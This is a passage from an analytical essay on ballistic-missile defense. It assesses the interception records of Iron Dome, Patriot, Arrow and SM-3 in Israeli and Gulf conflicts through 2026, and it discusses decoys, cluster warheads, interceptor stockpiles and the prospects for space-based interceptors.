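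Iran's attack on Israel on April 13, 2024, shows how much the choice matters. Fetter and Wright (2025), in *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?*, reconstructed the attack from press reports. Iran launched 110 to 130 ballistic missiles and more than 200 drones. US officials said about half of the missiles failed before reaching Israel, so 50 to 70 arrived. Nine or ten of those hit the ground. The table assumes that 55 of 110 missiles arrived and ten hit the ground, that none of 220 drones did, and that the defenses fired at every missile that arrived.

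| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed, out of those engaged | 45 ÷ 55 | 82% |
| Missiles destroyed, out of those launched | 45 ÷ 110 | 41% |
| Missiles and drones that never hit Israel, out of all launched | 320 ÷ 330 | 97% |

The last figure is close to the 99 percent that an Israeli military spokesman claimed after the attack. It counts as missile defense successes both missiles that broke down and slow drones that aircraft shot down. The first figure is the most useful for judging the interceptors. Fetter and Wright's full range is 80 to 87 percent, somewhat higher than Lamb and Grego's 70 to 80 percent for 2024. Fetter and Wright are critics of US midcourse defense, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate Israel's success.

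None of these rates is the chance that a single interceptor hits. If the defenders fired two interceptors at each missile, an overall rate of 80 to 85 percent would mean that each interceptor had about a 55 to 60 percent chance of hitting. GMD's rate per shot is similar, with 11 hits in 20 tests, or 55 percent. The comparison is rough because nobody has published how many interceptors the defenders fired that night, but the defense of Israel could have succeeded even if its interceptors often missed.

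### How Iron Dome chooses its targets

Iron Dome faces a much easier target than an Iranian missile, but far more of them. An engagement goes as follows:

1. A radar detects the rocket soon after launch and measures its path.
2. A computer extends that path to the ground and predicts where the rocket will land. A simple rocket can't steer, so its landing point is fairly predictable once its engine has burned out.
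3. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the battery lets it fall.
4. If the rocket is heading for a populated area or an important site, the battery launches an interceptor toward a predicted meeting point.
5. The interceptor corrects its course with its own sensor and explodes close to the rocket.

An Israeli military spokesman quoted in The Algemeiner's *Is Iron Dome a Failure?* said an Iron Dome battery has 15 to 30 seconds to detect a launch, predict the rocket's path and plan the interception.

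The third step saves many interceptors. CSIS reports that groups in Gaza launched 4,500 rockets and mortar shells into Israel in the 2014 war, and that Iron Dome engaged only about 800, or 18 percent. The earlier cost comparison assumed it would engage half. At 18 percent, the cost ratio per rocket fired would have been about 18 instead of 50. But the saving shrinks as rockets become more accurate. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* reports that 24 percent of arriving rockets threatened populated areas in 2014, compared with 40 percent in a short conflict in 2022.

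Ignoring harmless rockets also makes the official rate hard to check. The military decides which rockets count as threats, and outsiders can't see its predictions. If the software draws a wide safety margin around each town, the battery will shoot at some rockets that would have landed harmlessly, and each of those interceptions raises the official total.

### The dispute over Iron Dome

Israeli officials claimed that Iron Dome stopped 85 percent of about 400 threatening rockets in November 2012, 92 percent (735 of about 800) in 2014, and 97 percent in 2022.

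Theodore Postol, an emeritus professor at MIT and a longtime critic of missile defense, rejected such figures. According to The National Interest's *Israel's Iron Dome*, Postol argued that an interceptor has to meet a rocket head-on to destroy the explosive in its nose. If it approaches from behind or above, it may only damage the rocket's body, and the explosive can still fall and detonate. In videos, Postol saw smoke trails from interceptors that turned back or dived onto their targets. He put the true success rate at 5 to 10 percent.

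Supporters of Iron Dome reply that amateur videos are too poor to show whether a warhead survived, and that the Israeli military has better recordings. But the military has released few of them.

Michael Armstrong, who teaches operations research at Brock University in Canada, tried to settle the question without video. Interceptors protect both people and buildings, while sirens and shelters mostly protect people. Property damage per rocket should therefore fall if interceptors work, and deaths and injuries should fall more than damage does if shelters improve.

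He compared two wars in which Israel had Iron Dome with two in which it didn't, and adjusted for the size of the rockets' warheads. The National Interest's *Iron Dome* gives his results as damage claims per 20 kg warhead:

| War | Iron Dome in use? | Damage claims per 20 kg warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, 2006 | No | 4.4 |
| Gaza, 2008–2009 | No | 3.9 |
| Gaza, 2012 | Yes | 4.3 |
| Gaza, 2014 | Yes | 1.5 |

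In 2014, damage per warhead was about 62 to 66 percent lower than in the two earlier wars without Iron Dome. Armstrong adjusted more carefully for how far an explosion reaches and estimated that Iron Dome stopped 59 to 75 percent of threatening rockets that year. That estimate includes rockets aimed at towns with no battery nearby, so the rate for defended areas should be higher. Armstrong considers the official rate of 92 percent plausible for those areas.

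Postol's estimate doesn't fit the 2014 data, because if nine out of ten interceptions had failed, each rocket should have done nearly as much damage as before. But the doubts about 2012 look justified. Armstrong's estimate for that war is at most 32 percent, and one of his two comparisons shows no benefit. Israeli police counted 109 rocket hits in urban areas, while the military reported 58. By 2014 Israel had twice as many batteries and newer software, so a real improvement is plausible.

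Armstrong's method also has limits, because it relies on Israeli government data and the two earlier wars took place in different parts of the country with different buildings and shelters. It can show whether Iron Dome made a large difference, but it can't distinguish a rate of 85 percent from one of 92 percent.

### Patriot's record in 1991 and after

In early 1991 the US Army used Patriot missiles against Iraqi Scuds fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, claimed 33 interceptions out of 33, and President Bush claimed 41 out of 42, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*.

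The House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* reports that the official success rate fell from 100 percent during the war to 96, 80, 70 and finally 52 percent, and that the Army had high confidence in only 25 percent. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), by GAO, the audit office of Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. It concluded that nobody had collected the data needed to know the true rate.

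Much of the error came from the way the Army scored hits. The Patriot of 1991 was designed to explode near its target, and its computer recorded a "probable kill" whenever the missile exploded near the Scud's calculated position, even if the Scud itself was much too far away to be damaged. Analysts then treated a lack of damage on the ground as proof of success, although some units had never looked for any. In Saudi Arabia the Army relied on one engineer, who spent 24 days there and often reached a crater after someone had filled it in. The evaluation team came from the Patriot program and related Army offices, with help from the manufacturer, Raytheon, which received $520,000 for the work.

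Postol studied videos of about 25 interception attempts and concluded that all but two to four had missed by hundreds of meters or more. His critics pointed out that a Scud travels 35 m between video frames, so the recording can make a good interception look late. That could explain an apparent miss of a few dozen meters, but not one of several hundred. The critics also argued that surviving warheads would have destroyed far more buildings, but some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and failed to explode properly. Israeli officers credited Patriot with destroying one warhead and perhaps damaging two others.

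The Scuds were hard to hit partly because they broke apart as they re-entered the atmosphere. At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired were aimed at debris or false targets. The debris acted as decoys, though Iraq hadn't intended it to, and pieces of a steel missile don't slow down in the air as quickly as balloon decoys do.

A software fault caused the worst failure. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had run continuously for more than 100 hours while a small error in its tracking calculation grew. The battery failed to track a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. Parnas had warned that programmers find such faults only in real use. But the war consisted of many small attacks, so the Army could correct the software before the fighting ended.

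Similar doubts arose in November 2017, when Houthi forces in Yemen fired a missile at the airport in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia said that a Patriot had shot it down. *Did American Missile Defense Fail in Saudi Arabia?* (Fisher, Schmitt and colleagues, 2017) reports evidence that the interceptors had failed. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, and his team concluded that the warhead had separated from the rear of the missile and flown over the Patriot batteries. The interceptors may have hit the empty rear section or missed entirely. The Washington Examiner's *Researchers suggest US missile defense system didn't shoot down missile* describes videos of an explosion at the airport while debris was falling on the city.

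Defense One's *Did the Saudis Shoot Down a Houthi Missile on Nov. 4?* (2017) replied that one doubtful case shouldn't shake confidence in a system with dozens of successful interceptions. That is fair, but later Saudi claims were no more convincing. In March 2018 the Houthis fired seven missiles at Riyadh, and Saudi Arabia said it had intercepted all of them. Lewis (2018), in *Patriot Missiles Are Made in America and Fail Everywhere*, found no evidence of any interceptions.

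Patriot has probably improved a lot since 1991. Its newer PAC-3 interceptors destroy missiles by colliding with them, so the Gulf War results are weak evidence about them. In 2026, Gulf states used Patriot and other systems against hundreds of Iranian missiles. Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, reports that by March 10 the United Arab Emirates claimed to have stopped 99 percent of them. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives 80 to 90 percent for some Gulf states, but adds "if true." These governments want to reassure residents and investors, and their figures don't show how much of the success was due to Patriot.

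### Israel's results from 2024 to 2026

On October 1, 2024, Iran fired again, this time without drones. Israel counted about 180 missiles, while Iranian and American officials counted 200. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that the difference may be missiles that failed.

Fetter and Wright estimate that Iran successfully launched about 165 missiles. At least 32 hit Nevatim, an air base in the south, and nine or ten landed around Tel Aviv. These hits would put the defenders' success rate at about 75 percent if they had tried to stop all 165. But they may have let many missiles fall on the base, where conventional explosives do limited damage, to save interceptors for the cities. Fetter and Wright therefore looked only at the Tel Aviv area. They estimate that 50 to 65 missiles arrived there and that the defenses stopped at most 80 to 86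 percent of them.

This estimate depends on counting points of light in a video filmed from Amman, Jordan. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* describes a replication, apparently of this analysis, that supports the conclusion. The replication also used video from Amman, so it's a better check on the counting than on the underlying evidence.

In June 2025, Iran launched about 550 missiles in 12 days. The Israeli military claimed interception rates of 90 to 95 percent during the war, but Ynetnews' *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war* reports that the figure given after the ceasefire was 86 percent. Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion* also gives 86 percent, as the share of missiles launched toward Israel that were intercepted. The ministry was evaluating systems it develops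 itself.

The BESA Center, an Israeli research institute, reached a similar result with a different method. Its *The Israel–Iran War* counts 59 to 64 missiles that hit Israeli soil. If a quarter of the 550 malfunctioned, which is a guess, about 410 arrived and the defenses stopped 84 to 86 percent of them. The interception rate would be 77 to 79 percent if half had malfunctioned, as in April 2024, and 87 to 88 percent if only a tenth had.

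Israel's military censorship is another source of error. TRT World, Turkey's state broadcaster, cites a report in The Telegraph that six missiles hit five Israeli bases without any public announcement. If BESA's count left out all six, adding them would lower its estimate by only one or two percentage points. Censorship could have hidden more hits, but it would take dozens to change the overall conclusion.

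The defense also performed worse as the war went on, which the average does not show. JINSA's *This is how Iran penetrated Israel's air defenses during the war* reports that 8 percent of missiles got through in the first six days and 16 percent in the second half of the war, even though Iran was firing fewer missiles. JINSA is a Washington institute that promotes US–Israeli military cooperation, so it has little reason to invent this decline.

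The next war began on February 28, 2026, and lasted until a ceasefire on April 8. On March 22 a military spokesman said that Israel had intercepted about 92 percent of more than 400 missiles, according to Arab News' *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted* (2026). That would mean about 32 got through, but Lappin reports in *Despite cluster challenge, Israel maintains high interception rate against Iranian missiles* that the military counted four "direct hits." Missiles with cluster warheads, which release dozens of small bombs high above the ground, probably account for most of the difference. The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* (2026) quotes an analyst who counted nine hits by single warheads and 30 by cluster warheads as of March 27.

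The totals published after the ceasefire disagree:

| Source | Missiles fired | Missiles that got through | Share that did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military, reported in April | About 550 | 90 | 84% |
| Leaked Israeli security data | Nearly 650 | 77 | 88% |

The first row comes from Israel Hayom's *Israel reveals numbers behind Operation Roaring Lion* (2026). The second comes from Al-Quds' *Hebrew Report Reveals Air Defense Systems Failed to Intercept a Quarter* (2026), a Palestinian newspaper's account of an Israeli press report. The New Arab also attributes a total of about 650 to the Israeli military, so the public doesn't have a firm count of the missiles fired.

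Both percentages include missiles that malfunctioned as if the defenses had stopped them. If a quarter malfunctioned, the defenses stopped between 78 and 84 percent of the rest, slightly worse than BESA's estimate for 2025. Performance again got worse over time, and about a quarter of the missiles got through in the last week before the ceasefire, according to Al-Quds.

Israel's air force also helped its defenses. FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) argues that in the 2025 war, Israeli aircraft took pressure off the interceptors by trapping many missiles in their underground bases. Israel Hayom reports that in 2026 Iran had planned several barrages a day, each with dozens of missiles, but managed only about ten missiles a day after the first days. These wars therefore don't show what interception rate the defenses could have sustained against Iran's full plan. The Israeli record also isn't purely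 one of terminal defense, because Arrow 3 and SM-3 intercepted some missiles in space.

### What "works" can fairly mean

A weapon that protects one ship or vehicle succeeds if it stops the missile aimed at it. In 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun never fired, because the crew had left it on standby. In January 2024 the destroyer Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away. Land-based versions have protected American bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar shells. Israeli tanks carry Trophy, which fires a burst of metal at an incoming anti-tank weapon. Militaries publicize successes more readily than failures, so outsiders can't calculate a reliable success rate for any of these systems.

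The best-supported claim about defending a whole country is that layered defenses have stopped roughly four out of five conventional ballistic missiles that reached Israel. That is a success, though the rate is lower than most official claims. The defenses covered a small area, and in the two longer wars the enemy's launchers were under heavy air attack.

The number of lives saved depends on the weapon. Armstrong estimates that Iron Dome prevented only three to six deaths in Israel in 2014, because the rockets were small and most people had shelters. Iranian missiles are far more dangerous. In 2026, 77 to 90 of them got through and killed 20 people in Israel. If the rest had also landed and been equally deadly, the death toll would have been roughly 120 to 170. Some would have malfunctioned anyway, so the interceptors prevented only part of those additional deaths, but they probably saved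 at least dozens of lives.

Shelters and warnings also helped keep casualties low. In 2014, improvements in civil defense cut injuries and deaths by 57 to 75 percent beyond what Iron Dome prevented. After the October 2024 attack, Israelis filed about $50 million in damage claims, but very few people were seriously injured because most had time to take cover.

An attacker can also succeed despite a high interception rate. Armstrong argues that Iran achieved much of its purpose in 2026 because its missiles and drones damaged refineries in the Gulf and halted tanker traffic through the Strait of Hormuz.

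## Is the phase of flight the real dividing line?

Israel and the United States have apparently destroyed some missiles in space, during midcourse, in real attacks. Terminal defenses have become less effective against cluster bombs and have run short of interceptors. So the phase of flight doesn't neatly separate the defenses that work from those that don't. The phase matters mainly because it affects how cheaply the attacker can imitate a warhead and how much ground one battery can protect. The damage done by a single missile that gets through matters at least as much, and that depends on the weapon rather than the phase.

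### Which hits in space are well supported?

Arrow 3 made its first combat interception on November 9, 2023. *Israeli Arrow System Downs First Missiles in Combat* (Giveh, 2023) reports that the target was a ballistic missile from the direction of the Red Sea, presumably fired by the Houthis. The public evidence is mainly a statement by Israel's defense ministry, which Binnie (2023) quotes.

SM-3 followed on April 13, 2024, when two American destroyers in the eastern Mediterranean fired at Iranian missiles heading for Israel. Business Insider reports that the ships fired four to seven SM-3s, a figure from unnamed defense officials, and that officials credited the ships with destroying at least four missiles. The Navy secretary later confirmed to lawmakers that the ships had used SM-3s. These accounts don't show which interceptor destroyed which missile.

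The attack of October 1, 2024, left better evidence. Arms Control Wonk counted 18 Arrow 3 launches in the video from Amman, and the US Navy said its ships had fired a dozen interceptors, for a total of about 30. The analysis assumes that 180 Iranian missiles got through their boost phase. The video shows 165 coming down, so the interceptors could have destroyed at most 15, which is about 8 percent of the attack and one missile for every two interceptors. If the defenders fired two interceptors at each target, they may have destroyed every missile they targeted in space.

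Even the figure of 15 is uncertain. Arms Control Wonk starts with 200 launches and subtracts 20 early failures. Fetter and Wright start with the 181 missiles that Israel counted and subtract about 10 percent for failures, which leaves roughly 165 before any interceptions. On that count, no missiles are missing from the video that could be credited to Arrow 3 and SM-3. Fetter and Wright do allow for five to ten hits in space near Tel Aviv, but only as an assumption. The main separate evidence is the Navy's claim to have destroyed "a handful" of missiles, which covers other weapons as well as SM-3.

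In June 2025 the United States fired about 80 more SM-3s, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, which doesn't count hits. Some interceptions in space were probably real, but nobody outside the governments involved can give a success rate.

The missiles probably carried no decoys. Fetter and Wright state that the missiles had no countermeasures, and Arms Control Wonk considers chaff, balloons and jammers unlikely. Press TV (2024), an Iranian state broadcaster, claimed instead that Emad missiles "would also have released their decoys," but that sounds more like a description of the design than a report of what happened. The Washington Institute says Iran will work on better penetration aids. In 2026 Defence Security Asia described Iranian imagery of a warhead among dozens of decoys, but this has no independent confirmation.

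The interceptors did have to tell the warhead apart from some debris. According to the BESA Center, an Iranian missile's empty motor and fuel tanks follow its warhead all the way down. But these are a few large pieces that nobody designed to look like a warhead. Like GMD's tests, the combat record therefore shows that hit-to-kill can work in space when the attacker makes little effort to hide the warhead.

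If Iran added good decoy balloons, they should confuse Arrow 3 for the same reason they would confuse GMD. Israel would still have Arrow 2, which works after the air has slowed the balloons. The United States has no terminal defense of its cities behind GMD.

### How attackers answer terminal defense

Atmospheric filtering doesn't help when every object in the payload is a real weapon. Lappin describes how an Iranian cluster warhead stays in one piece until it is just under 10 km up, then scatters small bombs over a wide area. The War Zone reports that a warhead typically carries 20 to 30 bombs, with up to 80 on the largest missiles. The BESA Center describes one version with 80 bombs, each containing 7 kg of explosive. That is 560 kg, within the range of Iran's ordinary warheads, so the attacker turns one target into 80 without giving up much explosive. Even if Iron Dome could hit every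 bomb, 80 of its interceptors would cost about $4 million, as much as one Arrow 3 interceptor.

Lappin reports that Israel therefore relies on Arrow 2 and Arrow 3 to destroy the missile before it opens. Intercepting that early shortens the usable terminal phase but doesn't eliminate it. A missile falling at 3 km/s on a 45-degree path takes about 33 seconds to go from 80 km, where drag on a plain balloon is already strong, to 10 km. Arrow 2 reaches about 50 km, so it can use the last 19 of those seconds.

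Israel stopped an estimated 78 to 84 percent of the missiles that arrived in 2026, down from 84 to 86 percent in 2025. Cluster warheads probably explain part of the decline, but Fox News, citing a JINSA report, says there were signs that Israel chose not to fire at certain cluster weapons in order to save its advanced interceptors.

An attacker can also build decoys heavy enough to keep up with a warhead in the atmosphere, but these decoys lose most of their price advantage. According to CSIS, American designers found this out in the 1960s. Chaff and decoys could roughly triple the weight of the payload. Another real warhead cost about as much as a decoy and was more certain to get through, so Air Force engineers came to prefer several warheads on one missile.

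Russia has used missiles with countermeasures against Ukraine, and CSIS notes that American-built defenses have intercepted some of these missiles. CSIS doesn't give a success rate, so the interceptions show only that the countermeasures can fail.

The atmosphere lets an attacker's missile maneuver, which it mostly can't do in space. Above about 100 km the air is too thin to steer against, and a warhead follows a predictable path. Lower down, both the missile and the interceptor can turn, and whether the interceptor hits depends partly on which can turn harder. Iran used a larger share of its newer missiles in October 2024 than in April, including the Fatah-1, whose warhead section has fins and a small motor. Fetter and Wright's estimated interception rate hardly changed between the two attacks, but with so few missiles, a modest effect of maneuvering wouldn't show up.

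Iran gained more by concentrating its fire. In October it left out the slow drones, whose long flight in April had given Israel time to prepare, and timed its missiles to arrive close together. About half of the missiles that came down were aimed at Nevatim air base. Arms Control Wonk estimates that the defenses stopped about 65 percent there, compared with 80 percent around Tel Aviv. Total hits in Israel rose from nine or ten in April to about 45 in October. The batteries near Nevatim may have been overloaded, or Israel may have chosen to protect Tel Aviv and let missiles hit the base.

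Drones fly in the atmosphere the whole way, but air drag doesn't help the defender tell armed drones from unarmed ones. A drone's engine makes up for the drag, so an unarmed drone can fly the same path at the same speed as an armed one. Fox News quotes an analyst's estimate of $30,000 for an Iranian attack drone, and an unarmed copy could be cheaper. But drones are slow enough for aircraft and guns to shoot down. In April 2024 aircraft shot down nearly all of the more than 200 drones that Iran sent. In 2026 JINSA put the interception rate above 90 percent for missiles and drones together, although JINSA is an advocacy institute and a combined rate can be high even if many missiles get through.

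Drones can also help missiles get through. In July 2026, Iran attacked an air base in Jordan with drones and missiles, killing three American soldiers, according to *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026). An unnamed US official told Turse that the combination had overwhelmed American defenses.

An attacker can also attack the radars, which both midcourse and terminal defenses need. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* discusses the possible damage or loss of several radars that provide targeting data for THAAD. The United States has received only 13 of these radars. Each THAAD battery has one radar for its 48 interceptors, so a single hit on the radar could disable the whole battery.

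### How far did the interceptor stocks fall?

An attack that the defense stops still uses up interceptors. In the 12 days of fighting in June 2025, the United States fired more than 150 of the 534 THAAD interceptors it had received, by CSIS's count. It also fired about 80 of the roughly 506 SM-3s it expected to have received by the end of that year. CSIS found that the United States had added no new THAAD interceptors to its stockpile since July 2023.

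The 2026 war strained Patriot much more. The table uses CSIS estimates from late July, after fighting had resumed, as reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war* gives the prewar Patriot figure, and Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* gives the production figures.

| Interceptor | US stock before the war | Left in late July 2026 | Production per year | Planned production per year |
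|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | About 2,300 | 759–827 | About 650, half of it for other countries | 2,000 |
| THAAD | 452 | 234–278 | 96 | 400 |

The real inventories are secret, and CSIS works from budget documents and reported use. In April it estimated that US forces had fired between 1,050 and 1,430 Patriot interceptors. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) reports internal Pentagon estimates from the same month of more than 1,200, which gives the CSIS estimate some official support.

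The THAAD figure is less certain. If the United States had received 534 and fired 150 in 2025, it would have had only about 384 left, unless new deliveries or older test missiles made up the difference. The stock fell by between 28 and 48 percent, depending on which starting figure is right.

By late July the United States had used about 1,500 Patriot interceptors. It now receives about 325 a year for itself, so replacing them at that rate would take more than four and a half years. Lockheed Martin plans to build more, but new orders take years to arrive. In May, Park expected the THAAD stock to recover by the end of 2029. He said Patriot's recovery depended on a large order whose deliveries would start in May 2029. The fighting in July has probably delayed both dates.

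The shortage also began before the war. CBS News reports that in December 2025 General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, warned that both stocks would stay strategically low until 2030. He blamed earlier transfers to Ukraine, the defense of Israel and weak industrial capacity. SM-3 use in 2026 was lower, partly because the warships stayed outside the Persian Gulf, but Park still didn't expect that stock to recover until early 2029.

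Some allies may be in a worse position. JINSA estimated during the war that Bahrain had used up to 87 percent of its Patriots, and the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait about 75 percent. These figures need confirmation. According to Breaking Defense (2026), defending Israel seems to have used a larger share of the available American interceptors than Iran used of its medium-range missiles.

The stocks lasted longer than some analysts expected. In March the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, predicted that US forces would run out of THAAD interceptors in about a month, Turse reports. More than 230 were left in July, mainly because Iran's launches had fallen sharply. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, about 125 a day, but a week later the rate was down by 90 percent, according to CSIS. If the early rate had continued and the United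 States had faced it alone, firing two interceptors at each missile, it would have used 250 a day and exhausted its entire prewar stock of Patriots and THAADs in 11 days.

### What the defenders changed

Israel and the United States reduced the number of launches by attacking missiles and launchers on the ground. Lappin cites the Israeli military's claim to have neutralized well over 70 percent of them. Outsiders can't easily check that figure, and Iran still resumed its attacks in July, but the fall in launches was large. Bombing launchers would be far riskier against North Korea, which could fire its nuclear missiles before it lost them.

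The defenders also saved interceptors by letting more missiles land. Turse's official said US forces did this only where they judged that a strike wouldn't endanger American lives. Iron Dome has never intercepted rockets heading for open ground, and the Americans were now applying the same idea to larger missiles. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, warned that low stocks might force the coalition to take more such risks.

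Cheaper weapons have helped against drones. CSIS lists laser-guided rockets, small interceptor drones and a land-based version of the Phalanx gun. But the United States didn't have enough of them, so its pilots sometimes fired air-to-air missiles that cost about $1 million each. Against ballistic missiles, CSIS sees no good substitute for Patriot, THAAD and the Navy's Standard missiles.

Lasers could cut the cost of a shot to little more than the price of electricity, but it is hard to deliver enough energy through the air. Fetter and Wright note that the United States gave up on an airborne laser against missiles because of limits on beam strength, control and how well light travels through the atmosphere. These limits are less severe against a slow drone a few kilometers away, so lasers may take over work from guns and cheap interceptors long before they replace Patriot.

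For now, intercepting a ballistic missile costs the defender far more than building it costs the attacker. Fetter and Wright estimate that two interceptors cost $4 million to $8 million for Arrow and $20 million to $25 million for SM-3, while Iran can probably build a medium-range missile for less than $1 million. They also calculate that in the October 2024 attack, the Arrow interceptors and the remaining damage cost one to three times as much as the property damage would have cost without a defense. With SM-3s, the figure would have been five to nine times. These estimates exclude loss of life and the wider war that Israel might have started if the attack had done serious harm.

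### Which conditions matter?

Fetter and Wright's figures also show that whether a defense is good enough depends on the warhead. A defense with an 85 percent chance of stopping each missile, about as good as Israel's, would have an 80 percent chance of letting through at least one of ten nuclear missiles. Cutting that risk to 10 percent would require a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. A single Hiroshima-sized bomb over Tel Aviv would kill about 100,000 people. The defense that protected Israel in 2024 would have failed against nuclear warheads, even with the same interceptors working in the same phases of flight.

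The table compares eight cases. The entries for the silo and city defenses come from calculations, because neither one ever faced an attack.

| Case | Can the attacker cheaply imitate the threat? | Defended area | Is leakage bearable? | Who pays less at the margin? | Time to intercept | Practice against real attacks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron Dome against rockets (terminal) | Little gain, because real rockets are cheap | Small | Yes | Attacker | Seconds | Yes | Works well |
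| Arrow 2 and David's Sling against single conventional warheads (terminal) | No, good decoys must be heavy | Small | Yes | Attacker | Tens of seconds | Yes | With Arrow 3, stopped about four in five |
| Arrow 3 and SM-3 against the same missiles (midcourse) | Yes, but Iran apparently hasn't | Small | Yes | Attacker | Minutes | Yes | Some hits, rate unknown |
| Arrow against cluster warheads (before they open) | No need, since every bomb is real | Small | Yes | Attacker | Less than for single warheads | Yes | More got through |
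| Aircraft, guns and cheap interceptors against drones | Yes | Many scattered sites | Usually | Depends on the weapon used | Minutes to hours | Yes | Stopped most |
| Safeguard's short-range defense of missile silos (terminal) | No, good decoys must be heavy | Small | Yes | Possibly the defender, if its choice of silos stays secret | Seconds | No | Closed within months |
| Short-range defense of all US cities against nuclear ICBMs (terminal) | No, good decoys must be heavy | Very large | No | Attacker | About ten seconds | No | Never built |
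| GMD against North Korean ICBMs (midcourse) | Yes | Very large | No | Attacker | Many minutes | No | 11 hits in 20 staged tests |

Midcourse and terminal defense both include promising and unpromising cases. Arrow 3 and GMD both intercept missiles in space, but Arrow 3 protects a small country from missiles that apparently carry no decoys, and Israel can survive a few misses. Terminal defense has a good record in Israel, but using it to protect every American city from nuclear attack would take thousands of sites whose interceptors hardly ever missed.

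More time doesn't guarantee success either. GMD has many minutes and Iron Dome has seconds, yet Iron Dome does much better.

The attacker spends less than the defender in most of these cases, including those where the defense succeeds. The cost ratio mainly affects how long the defense can last, as the Patriot interceptor stocks show, and the defender can gain time by destroying launchers.

Practice is harder to judge, because both sides get it. Israel has had several chances to learn from Iranian attacks, but Iran learned too, as its October 2024 attack showed. To improve its defense from one attack to the next, a country must also survive the missiles that get through, which it may not do if they carry nuclear warheads.

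These conditions tend to occur together, so we can't tell from eight cases how much each one contributes. Small countries under frequent conventional attack can usually tolerate the missiles that get through and have had plenty of practice intercepting them, while a national defense against nuclear missiles has neither advantage. The most useful test would be an attack that differed from Iran's only in releasing dozens of good balloon decoys beside each warhead.

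## Could better sensors or interceptors in space reverse the verdict?

Defenders have four possible ways around the decoy problem. They can track the threat cloud for longer, carry more kill vehicles, hit the missile before it releases its warheads and decoys, or wait until the atmosphere separates the decoys from the warheads and build enough batteries to cover the country. All four could help against a small or poorly prepared attack, but none yet works at a reasonable cost against an attacker with a few years to respond.

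### Longer looks and smarter software

The National Academies' 2012 redesign would have used several X-band radars to watch the threat cloud for much longer than GMD can. To save money, the Pentagon instead built its new radar in Alaska to use the S-band, which has a longer wavelength. Wright notes that X-band could give about three times better range resolution, which is the smallest distance between two points that a radar can distinguish along its line of sight. If an X-band radar can separate points 15 cm apart, an S-band radar needs them to be about 45 cm apart. A warhead one meter long would then appear as about two slices on the S-band radar instead of seven.

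Sharper radar would expose a crude replica with the wrong shape or wobble. It still wouldn't reveal what is inside a metal-coated balloon.

Watching for longer reduces random errors, which shrink with the square root of the number of measurements. A sensor that takes 100 independent readings of a balloon's temperature cuts its random error to a tenth. But if the attacker has painted the balloons so that their temperatures vary by 10°C, the defender can measure each temperature accurately and still not know which one belongs to the warhead.

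The extra time helps most when the objects change. For example, when they pass into the Earth's shadow, the empty balloons cool more than the one holding the warhead, but the attacker can prepare for that too.

Machine learning might find faint patterns in wobble or cooling that no engineer had written a rule for. But no program can do better than the signals allow. For a test with equal numbers of warheads and decoys:

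best possible accuracy = (1 + D) ÷ 2

D measures how much the two sets of signals differ, from 0 when they are statistically identical to 1 when they never overlap. If D is 0.1, even the best possible program is right only 55% of the time. The attacker largely controls D by choosing the decoys.

The program also needs training examples. Without any of North Korea's own decoys, American engineers would have to use simulations and decoys they designed themselves. A high score, like GMD's test record, would then be weak evidence that the program could recognize North Korea's decoys.

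### More kill vehicles on each rocket

The Next Generation Interceptor would ease the shortage of shots by carrying several kill vehicles. If each of the 21 planned interceptors carries four, and they join the current 44, the defender will have 128 shots. That is enough to shoot twice at each of the 60 objects in the earlier example of ten warheads with five decoys each. At a hit probability of 0.55 per shot, the chance of stopping all ten warheads rises from one in 12,000 to about one in ten, and the average number that get through falls from six to two.

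That is a large improvement, and it would cost only about $2.3 billion at the purchase price of $111 million per interceptor. But the improvement would be lost if each missile released 100 balloons, because the 128 shots would then face 1,010 objects and stop fewer than one of the ten warheads on average. A booster fault would also waste all four kill vehicles on that rocket.

The schedule has slipped repeatedly. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reported that the Missile Defense Agency wanted to field the interceptor by 2028, and that the competing companies said they could deliver the first ones a year earlier. GAO already considered the schedule optimistic. It warned that any major design problem could disrupt the plan, because the agency intended to begin production before finishing the design.

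The agency then chose Lockheed Martin over Northrop Grumman sooner than planned, and its director later blamed the early choice for a delay, according to Defense Daily's *MDA’s Next-Gen Interceptor And First Hypersonic Defense Systems Already Running Late*. The agency now promises the interceptor for 2030.

### Why orbits require so many interceptors

Boost-phase interception would help the defender more than better midcourse sensors could. The attacker needs another large rocket to imitate an ICBM whose engines are burning, and that costs far more than a plastic balloon decoy. But few interceptors could reach the missile in time, because nearly all of those in orbit are out of range when it takes off.

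Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many a defense would need. They use a model that Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, two supporters of Brilliant Pebbles, published in 1990. It amounts to:

interceptors in orbit ≈ M × 4R² sin L ÷ (r + vt)²

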